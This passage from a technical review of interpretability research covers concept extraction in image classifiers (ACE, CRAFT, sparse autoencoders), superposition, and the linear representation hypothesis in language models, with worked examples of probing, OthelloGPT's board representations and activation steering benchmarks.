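To test whether the concepts matter to the network, Ghorbani and colleagues deleted segments from new pictures. Removing the segments for the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had got right. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly. The segments are therefore enough for the network to classify some objects without their overall shape. But these tests show only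 that the network responds to the segments, which may contain much more than the concept people see in them.

### Splitting activations into parts

ACE puts each segment in exactly one group, so a segment that shows both fur and grass can't count as both. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) also argue in *CRAFT* that filling the space around a segment with a constant colour can create artefacts, and that throwing away outliers loses information. Their method, CRAFT, uses rectangular crops instead of segments and describes each crop as a sum of several concepts.

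CRAFT starts with the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, since the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It averages the activations of each crop over positions and puts them in a matrix A with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then looks for two smaller matrices:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Each column of W is the direction of a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in a crop. Since no entry in either matrix can be negative, concepts can only add to one another. This suits layers after a ReLU, whose activations are never negative.

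If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. The idea is that later layers merge different patterns from the same class, which an earlier layer may still keep separate. In an odd-one-out test with five crops, 37 non-experts chose correctly 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the sub-concepts. The improvement for 36 experts, from 70% to 75%, wasn't statistically significant. These scores are much lower than ACE's 99%, but the odd crop in CRAFT's test came from the same class, which probably made the task harder.

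CRAFT ranks concepts by their total Sobol indices rather than their TCAV scores, because gradients can be noisy. To estimate the indices, it multiplies each coefficient in U by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. A concept's index is the expected share of the variation in the class score that would remain if all the other multipliers stayed fixed. Suppose a class score is the sum of two concepts' contributions, 3 and 1. Variance grows with the square of the contribution, so the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. A concept that lowered the score by 3 would also get 0.9, because squaring removes the sign.

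Fel, Picard and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's answers for new pictures. The table gives the accuracy of participants who saw explanations divided by the accuracy of those who saw none. A value of 1 means the explanations didn't help. The table also includes Grad-CAM, the saliency method, for comparison.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
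|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most in the husky test, where people had to discover a planted bias. Part of its lead over ACE comes from maps that show where each concept is in a picture, but it still scored 1.38 without them. In the fox test, where people had to understand complex mistakes, they did worse with CRAFT or ACE than with no explanation. Concepts that people find coherent can therefore still mislead them about how the network decides.

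### One objective with different constraints

ACE and CRAFT look quite different, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that both solve a version of the same problem:

minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖²

The columns of V are the directions, U contains the coefficients, and the methods differ only in the constraints they place on these. K-means gives each picture a coefficient of 1 for a single direction and 0 for the rest. PCA, which GANSpace uses, keeps the directions at right angles to each other. NMF uses no negative numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that calculates the coefficients from the activations, and only a few coefficients can be nonzero. It typically has many more directions than the layer has units.

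A layer with two units shows how much the constraints matter. Suppose that stripes produce the activations (1, 2), grass produces (2, 1), and a striped animal on grass produces their sum, (3, 3). With two directions, the methods give these solutions:

| Method | Directions | Coefficients for stripes, grass, both | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | (1.5, 1.5) and (3, 3) | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
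| PCA | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | (2.12, −0.71), (2.12, 0.71), (4.24, 0) | 0 |
| NMF | (1, 2) and (2, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0 |

K-means groups the stripes picture with the grass picture because they are closer to each other than to the picture that has both. PCA reconstructs all three pictures exactly, but its directions stand for "stripes plus grass" and "grass minus stripes". NMF finds the two concepts, but it could equally well have returned (1, 0) and (0, 1), the units themselves, which also reconstruct all three pictures exactly without negative numbers.

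Sparsity rules out that second NMF solution, because describing the three pictures with the units takes six non-zero coefficients, while describing them with stripes and grass takes four. But an SAE that may use three directions can add (1, 1) for "striped animal on grass". Each picture then needs only one coefficient, three in total, even though the activations were built from only two concepts. A sparse, accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the SAE has found the directions the activations were built from.

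Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared three of the methods on the layer before the output of ResNet-50, using 10 ImageNet classes. They measured instability by running each method on different subsets of the pictures and comparing the directions it found.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of coefficients equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
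| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

They prefer NMF as a compromise. PCA always has the lowest reconstruction error for a given number of directions, but it can miss a concept that is present in every image. If every picture of a dog shows the dog's head, the head adds nothing to the variation that PCA captures.

A good reconstruction also doesn't mean that the network uses a concept. As Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out, "grass" may be necessary to reconstruct the activations for a picture of a St Bernard even if grass has no effect on the class score. They use separate importance scores to identify such cases. For lemons, peel texture had the highest importance score in 90% of the pictures. The scores also help explain some mistakes, such as when the network took a cathedral roof for a lemon because of the roof's wedge shape.

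Concept bottleneck models predict a class from a layer of labelled concepts, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that the values of these concepts can't be negative either. Both these models and the methods without labels therefore describe activations as sums of non-negative amounts of certain directions. Together, these sums form a cone. In the two-unit example, the cone between (1, 2) and (2, 1) contains all three pictures, and so does the wider cone between the two axes.

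### Units that respond to cats and cars

These methods are needed because concepts don't always lie on single units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the units of InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and thought that most of them were understandable. But they also found polysemantic units, like the 31% that Mu and Andreas found in a scene network. For example, one unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Pictures optimised to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so the unit doesn't seem to detect a subtle feature they share.

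Polysemantic units make it harder to follow a calculation through the network. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues also found a case where the network seems to create this mixture itself. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit for cars, which looks for windows above wheels. The next layer has no such unit, and the car unit feeds into several units that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, so the mixture isn't simply a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units for more important tasks, and that later layers can still recover the dog signal as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together. This detailed case study covers only one circuit in one network.

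### More concepts than units

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer stores more concepts than it has units by giving them directions that aren't at right angles. For instance, three concepts fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If xⱼ is the amount of concept j in a picture and vⱼ is its direction, the activation vector is the sum of all xⱼvⱼ. Measuring it along the direction of concept i gives

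xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other concepts j

The sum after xᵢ is interference from the other concepts. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles.

| Concepts present | Activations | Along A | Along B | Along C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the interference is negative and a ReLU in the next layer removes it. When A and B are both present, they can still be identified, but each appears at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, giving the same activations as an image that contains none of them.

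Superposition therefore works best when concepts are rare. If three concepts each appear independently in 5% of pictures, only about 5% of the pictures that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, 57% do. In the small artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, more concepts shared the same dimensions when the concepts were rarer. Their directions formed regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedrons, although the researchers suspect that this regularity is partly specific to their model. Real layers have more dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

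Superposition can explain why single units match concepts better than random directions do, even though learned mixtures of units do better still. Suppose a layer has three units for poodles, beagles and collies, and spreads cars evenly over all three:

| Picture | Activations | Along the car direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) |
|---|---|---|
| Poodle | (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 |
| Car | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 1 |
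| Poodle and beagle | (1, 1, 0) | 1.15 |

Unit 1 responds most strongly to poodles, so network dissection labels it "poodle", and its weaker response to cars falls below the threshold. No single unit is a good car detector, because each one responds more strongly to some kind of dog. The mixture separates the car from the poodle with a cut-off of 0.8, and is wrong only when two kinds of dog appear together. Similarly, the mixtures in Net2Vec usually did at least as well as the best single unit.

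Each of these findings has other possible explanations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas in its title. Polysemantic units are consistent with superposition but don't prove it. For example, if "striped" is (0.6, 0.8) and "furry" is (−0.8, 0.6), both units respond to both concepts because the concepts are rotated away from the axes, not because there are more concepts than units. Mixtures of units can also outperform single units by averaging out noise.

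### Missing curve detectors

If superposition is common, an SAE should find meaningful directions that no unit matches. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tested this on the first five layers that Olah and colleagues had studied. The SAEs had two to eight times as many directions as there were units and trained on about five billion activation vectors. They rewrote each vector x as

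x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ(x) is its coefficient. Training penalised large coefficients so that most of them would be zero.

The most informative test was on curve detectors, units that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. They are among the best-understood units in InceptionV1, but the known ones miss some angles. Gorton drew artificial curves at many angles and sizes and measured how each direction responded. Some SAE directions closely matched the known units, and others responded to curves at the missing angles.

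The SAE also split a unit that responds to curves at two very different angles. It produced one direction for each angle and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third direction was an error and trained more SAEs with higher penalties. As the penalty rose, the third direction weakened and the other two strengthened, as one would expect if the concepts were separate. Some units that earlier researchers couldn't categorise contributed to several clearer directions each, such as brightness gradients at different angles.

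The missing curves are better evidence than a list of interesting pictures, because the gaps were known in advance and each direction can be tested systematically with artificial curves. But a mixture of two neighbouring curve detectors could also respond most strongly to an angle between them, even if the network doesn't use that angle as a concept. Changing these directions and measuring the effect on later layers would help to show whether it does. Gorton describes the work as a very early report that gives examples rather than a systematic test.

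The SAEs were also trained on too few units. InceptionV1 divides its layers into branches with different filter sizes, and the curve SAE used only the 5 × 5 branch. When Gorton trained an SAE on all the branches of that layer, even the most specialised direction had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5 × 5 branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers as well. An SAE trained on a single layer or branch may therefore capture only part of a concept.

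### Different directions in every run

Little in the residual stream of a vision transformer makes concepts line up with single coordinates, so learned directions are especially useful there. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on several large image networks, including DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, and SigLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures much as CLIP was. The SAEs reconstructed the activations better than versions of NMF that can handle negative activations, but retraining the same SAE gave quite different directions.

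To measure this, Fel, Lubana and colleagues paired each direction from one run with a direction from another to maximize the average cosine. The table shows the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 directions. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

| Method | Variation in activations explained | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
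| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret an average of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear in a new run and the rest are replaced. The average alone doesn't show this, since it would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. Either way, a direction named in one run may not appear in the next. In one example, the second most important concept for rabbits had a best match of only 0.58 in another run.

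Their solution, the archetypal SAE, requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. They first use k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 typical activation vectors, which the SAE then learns to mix. The relaxed version in the table also lets each direction deviate slightly from its mixture. It reconstructs the activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and is about as stable as NMF.

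Part of this stability may come from the starting directions. In the paper's sample code, each direction starts from a preassigned typical vector, so runs that use the same typical vectors start from the same directions. An ordinary SAE starts from random directions. Starting it from the typical vectors instead would show how much the restriction itself contributes to the stability.

Stable directions can still be wrong, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues also tested them against known answers. They made collages of four objects chosen from a set of 9 to 20 and checked whether they could tell from a single coefficient when each object was present. Accuracy was between 80% and 83% for ordinary SAEs and about 95% for archetypal ones. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the number of objects in the set, so ordinary SAEs did rather poorly.

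Another test compared each class's output weights with the SAE directions. On ResNet-50, the average cosine with the closest direction was 0.31 for an ordinary SAE with 32,000 directions and 0.62 for a relaxed archetypal one. The ideal value isn't necessarily 1. If the weights for "zebra" were an equal mixture of perpendicular directions for stripes and horse shapes, a perfect set of concepts would score only 0.71 for that class.

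### Concepts that don't add up to the prediction

An explanation can include convincing pictures for every concept and still misrepresent how the network reaches its answer. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue that earlier tests often missed this problem. Some tests deleted concepts, which can give the later layers unfamiliar input. Others passed the concepts through another network before comparing outputs, so the results depended partly on calculations that users never saw.

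Their own measure, SURF, uses only what the explanation provides. It multiplies the amount of each concept in a picture by the concept's importance for a class and adds up the results:

estimated class score = Σ (importance × amount of concept)

It then compares the estimates for all classes with the network's real outputs. One of its error measures is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two match. This is 0 for a perfect explanation and 1 at worst.

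To check the measure, Kumar and Ahuja used the output layer's own weights as a perfect explanation and then replaced parts of it with random numbers. The error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 when the directions were random as well. An older measure from a method called ICE gave a perfect score even with random importances, because it never used them. Another measure, from ConceptSHAP, gave completely random concepts a better score than the perfect explanation.

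They then tested seven methods with five concepts per class on a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object. These are four of the results:

| Method | Share of probability misplaced | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% |

The SAE did best, but its explanation still misplaced almost a fifth of the probability. HU-MCD did better than ICE and CRAFT, possibly because it represents each concept by several directions instead of one. CRAFT usually identified the right class but did no better than random concepts on the probability measure.

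The result for CRAFT is partly due to how it defines importance. It uses Sobol indices, which measure shares of variation and have no sign, so they were never meant to add up to a class score. But its estimates also ranked the classes in an order almost unrelated to the network's, with a rank correlation of 0.07, and multiplying all the estimates by the same number wouldn't change that. Kumar and Ahuja suggest another reason is that CRAFT and most of the other methods find the concepts for each class using only pictures of that class, so these concepts describe pictures of other classes badly.

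SURF applies only to the last layer, where the network's own calculation is a weighted sum. It doesn't test whether directions in earlier layers are faithful or whether people understand the directions. Only HU-MCD and the related MCD improved steadily with more concepts.

### Regions as well as directions

All of these results rely on a direction meaning roughly the same thing everywhere in a layer. A view called the polytope lens challenges this assumption. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(unit 1 + unit 2 − 3). Raising unit 1 by 1 does not change the output if the activations start at (1, 1), but it raises the output by 1 if they start at (2, 2). The line where unit 1 + unit 2 equals 3 separates the region where the output stays at 0 from the region where it varies. With many ReLUs, such boundaries divide the activation space into a huge number of flat-sided regions called polytopes.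 The later layers act as a single linear function within each polytope, so a direction's effect is constant there but can change at the border.

On this view, an activation's region can matter as much as how far it extends along a direction. Context mattered for the GAN's door units, which could add doors to buildings but not to the sky. Despite its faults, k-means describes concepts as regions, because it groups the points nearest to each centre.

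Describing a network only by its regions isn't practical, however. If 256 ReLUs can each be on or off, there are up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations, and hardly any two pictures would share one. Researchers would have to group regions that behave alike, and one way is to find a direction that has nearly the same effect across many neighbouring regions. They can measure how consistent a direction's effect is by taking the same step along it from many different pictures and comparing the results.

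## Linear directions in language models

The search for concept directions began with word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that a language model had learned vectors in which pairs of words with the same relation were separated by similar steps. For example, if "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, 3) and "king" is (4, 1), the step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2). Adding that step to "king" gives (4, 3), which should lie close to "queen".

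Researchers test this with analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". They calculate b − a + c from the words' vectors and choose the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Lee, Canby and colleagues report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, got 75% right on one such test but less than 30% on a larger one. The royal example is therefore weak evidence about other relations between words. It also shows only how the vectors are positioned relative to one another, not whether a network uses the differences between them to compute anything.

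### Probes and control tasks

A word vector is the same in every sentence, but a language model computes a new vector in each layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A token's vector can reflect only the text up to that token. In "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", the vectors for "bar" are identical because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. Researchers therefore often probe the last token of a text.

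Hewitt and Liang's test with random labels, which shows how much a probe can memorise, comes from work on parts of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), they give every distinct word a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears, so "lamp" might always count as a verb. They call this a control task, and a probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 97% on real tags and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. A probe that scores 96% and 70% is slightly less accurate but is better evidence that the model represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, which usefully corrects Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers.

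Control tasks rely on the assumption that the activations can't contain the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this after testing a method that probes a model through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method got 74% of the random tags right and about 94% of the real ones, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. A random tag still depends on the word, and the activations usually identify the word, so low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe learned the task entirely by itself.

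A good control task preserves any shortcut a probe could use on the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning recover the right answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only a vector's position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

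### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs and flip the discs they enclose. OthelloGPT is a small language model that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without seeing a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that a non-linear probe could read the board state from OthelloGPT's activations, but linear probes did poorly. This looked like clear evidence that a network can represent a concept without a linear direction.

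Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by whether it was black or white. The table shows how many squares each probe classified correctly.

| Probe | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37.0% | 37.0% |
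| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always choosing the most common state of each square at that point in the game would give 61.8% accuracy. The 75% for black and white is about what a probe would get by identifying empty squares and guessing the colour of every disc, since roughly half the board is empty on average over a game.

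The "mine"/"yours" and black/white labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't convert one into the other. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black if m and t are equal, and white otherwise. Suppose a weighted sum of m and t plus a constant were positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores of the two black cases add up to twice the constant, and so do the scores of the two white cases, so the constant would have to be both positive and negative. A non-linear probe can get the colour by multiplying m by t.

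Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream in each layer and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. When they flipped a disc, the average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. The earlier paper's method, which adjusts the activations step by step using a non-linear probe, gave an average of 0.12. This is strong evidence that the model uses the directions, because the researchers knew exactly which moves should become legal.

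The board state doesn't fully explain how the model chooses its moves. From the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are left, although changing its internal board state still changed its moves late in the game.

A linear probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a unit whose value is the square of a distance. The unit represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's formula uses squared distance.

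### Three meanings of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that people make when they call a concept linear:

- **Subspace:** the step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman".
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept, such as whether the next word will be French or English.
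- **Intervention:** adding a direction to the activations changes the concept in the output, for example from "king" to "queen", without changing unrelated concepts.

They connect these claims through the way a language model chooses its next word. After the last layer, the model has a vector x for the text so far and an output vector u for every possible next word. The score of a word is x · u, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. So

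log [P(queen) / P(king)] = x · (u_queen − u_king)

The right-hand side is a linear measurement of x along the vector from "king" to "queen", so the subspace claim and the measurement claim are compatible.

Intervention is harder, because a step that changes one concept may change another. Suppose the output vectors differ by (1, 0) from male to female words and by (1, 1) from English to French words. Moving x by (1, 0) raises the log-odds of both a female word and a French word by 1. Moving x by (1, −1) raises the log-odds of a female word by 1 without changing those of a French word. The direction that measures gender is therefore 45 degrees from the direction that changes only gender.

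Park and colleagues remove this difference by changing how they measure angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the change as a pair of transformations:

u′ = A(u − u₀) and x′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀx

where A is an invertible matrix and u₀ is a constant vector. The matrices cancel in the dot product, and subtracting u₀ lowers every word's score by the same amount, so all the probabilities stay the same. In the example, we can choose an A that leaves the gender difference at (1, 0) and moves the language difference from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The same choice turns the intervention (1, −1) into (1, 0), so one direction now both measures gender and changes it. The dot product in the new coordinates is what Park and colleagues call the causal inner product. They choose it so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles.

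Any other invertible A would also leave the predictions unchanged, so the model's output alone doesn't determine the angle between two concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

Park and colleagues found directions in Llama 2 for gender, translation, plurals and countries' capitals, but not for the relation between a part and a whole. They also reported that the directions for independent concepts were nearly at right angles. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles too, so this second finding is weaker evidence than it seems. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same geometry almost everywhere, including where the theory doesn't predict it.

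The formal account originally needed pairs of opposites, such as male and female. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend it to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal. But the derivation still starts from the formula for next-word probabilities, which applies only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues warn against using the account to justify claims about earlier layers, where most researchers look for directions and usually find the clearest ones.

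### Steering with averages and with learned features

The simplest way to steer a language model is to add a difference of means to its activations, as in the edits that added glasses to photographs of faces. To make a model write more favourable film reviews, a researcher subtracts its average activations for negative reviews from those for positive ones, then adds a multiple of the difference to the activations in one layer while the model writes.

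Researchers have used linear directions to shift the sentiment of text from several models. Lee and colleagues report that both steering and probing for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the output. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that stronger steering always made the responses follow the user's instructions less well.

Sparse autoencoders supply directions without labelled examples. The best-known one is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic. Raising this feature made the model write about the bridge. They did this by clamping, which means fixing the feature's coefficient at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the steps. The SAE splits an activation x into its learned directions and an error that they don't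 account for. The researcher replaces the coefficient z of one feature by the value α, adds everything up again and puts the error back. All the other terms stay the same, so the result is

x′ = x + (α − z)d

where d is the feature's direction. If α is 10, the model gets 10d when the text has nothing to do with the bridge and only 2d when the coefficient is already 8. Clamping is therefore ordinary steering with a step that depends on the text.

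The Golden Gate Bridge feature shows that one direction can control the topic of a model's output. But we can't infer from this one success how often a sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains a useful direction for a concept that someone wants to detect or change.

### Simple methods against sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues tested concept detection and steering for 500 concepts in two versions of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. Each concept had 144 training texts. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the half that contained the concept, and the other half were ordinary Gemma responses without it. The detection test included difficult negatives, which used a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 separately for the presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic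 mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
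| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, learns one direction for both detecting and steering a concept. Both methods steered the model much better than the difference of means did, but asking the model to include the concept worked best. Prompting has an advantage because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions.

A direction that detects a concept accurately can still be poor for steering. The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Choosing SAE features with labelled texts closed most of the gap in detection but did not improve steering.

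A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914 on the detection test. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical quirks in text written by a language model. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a method has found anything that only the network represents.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection on 113 existing labelled text data sets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, such as few examples, rare concepts or wrong labels, because a probe on a few meaningful features is less likely to overfit. For each data set, they chose the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Including SAE probes did not improve average results with few examples or rare concepts, and slightly worsened results under normal conditions.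 Because wrong labels make validation data unreliable, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in that condition, and again found no advantage. SAE probes also often did worse on new kinds of text, such as a translation into another language.

SAEs can retain the information despite these results. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained probes for laughter, emotion and accent in a model that generates speech. From layer 8 onwards, probes on the activations had an AUC above 0.99, and probes on the SAE's coefficients were nearly as accurate. Some accents had only one speaker each, so those probes may have detected the voice rather than the accent.

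Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because the features had bad labels. They relabelled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They labelled a feature with a tag if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. With these labels, SAE steering performed almost as well as LoRA on several of the site's forums, but worse than prompting.

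This is good evidence that labelling was part of the problem. However, the test differs from AxBench because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each forum. Their result shows how well an SAE can steer when it has a suitable feature, while AxBench comes closer to measuring how well it steers when a user starts with a list of concepts.

### Circles and spirals

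Language models represent some concepts in more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and do the same for the months. Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The step from Monday to Tuesday is then (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), which points almost the opposite way. Moving one day later is a rotation, so no fixed direction can represent it.

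A linear probe could still recognise each day, since a straight cut can separate any one of the seven points from the other six. So whether the days of the week count as linear depends on whether the concept is a single day, such as Tuesday, or the order of the days.

Other researchers found that numbers form a spiral in three language models that add two-digit numbers. In a simple spiral, one coordinate grows with the number while two others go round a circle once every ten steps. A number's size then has a direction, but its last digit corresponds to a position on the circle, where 9 is next to 0, so 19 and 20 are neighbours. In some recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, a word's position in a sequence determines a vector's length rather than its direction.

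These cases count against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent all concepts as single directions. The hypothesis could accommodate them by allowing a concept to occupy a plane or a larger subspace, but it would then be a different and much less restrictive claim. The weak form says only that some concepts are directions, so individual counterexamples such as the days of the week can't refute it.

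Merullo and colleagues studied when linear directions appear for relations such as the one between a country and its capital. They tested whether a fixed linear map turns the model's vector for a country into its vector for the capital. Such maps worked for relations whose members often occur together in the training text and failed for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. This is a correlation, and frequent pairs may also differ from rare ones in other ways.

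### A hypothesis that people assume

Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Their main complaint is that researchers often assume the hypothesis instead of testing it. They classify 11 papers as giving supporting examples, 6 as giving counterexamples and nearly 40 as using the hypothesis to justify a linear method, such as a probe, an SAE or a steering vector. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to read and control models through their activations, presents the hypothesis as the foundation of the field.

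A steering vector that works would still work if the hypothesis were false, so this criticism doesn't invalidate the experiments, but it does weaken the reasons for trying only linear methods. Evidence about one concept in one layer also doesn't carry over to other concepts or layers, even when the concepts have the same name. For example, Park and colleagues studied gender through pairs such as "king" and "queen", while Templeton and colleagues looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Findings from one model may also not hold in a new one, which may represent the same concept differently.

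Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers should specify a model, a location in it, a concept and a set of inputs for every claim. Researchers should also specify whether they are claiming that a representation has formed or that the model uses it. A representation has formed if some linear function of the activations predicts the concept with an average error of at most ε, a tolerance fixed in advance. The model uses the representation if changing it changes the output in the way the concept implies.

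In OthelloGPT's middle layers, the probe's error is about 1% for "mine or yours" and 25% for "black or white". With a tolerance of 5%, only "mine or yours" counts as linear. Nanda and colleagues' interventions are evidence that the model uses this direction. With a tolerance of 30%, both concepts would count as linear, so the classification depends heavily on the tolerance the researcher chooses. A concept such as "black or white" could meet the looser tolerance merely because half the squares are empty.

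The definition makes individual claims testable but doesn't explain the pattern in the results. Park and colleagues' theory predicts linear structure at the last layer, but experiments mostly find the clearest directions in middle layers. Several of the circles and spirals also appeared in middle or late layers of the same kinds of model. Lee and colleagues list the mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem, along with why some concepts have a direction in a model and others don't.

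## Image networks and language models compared

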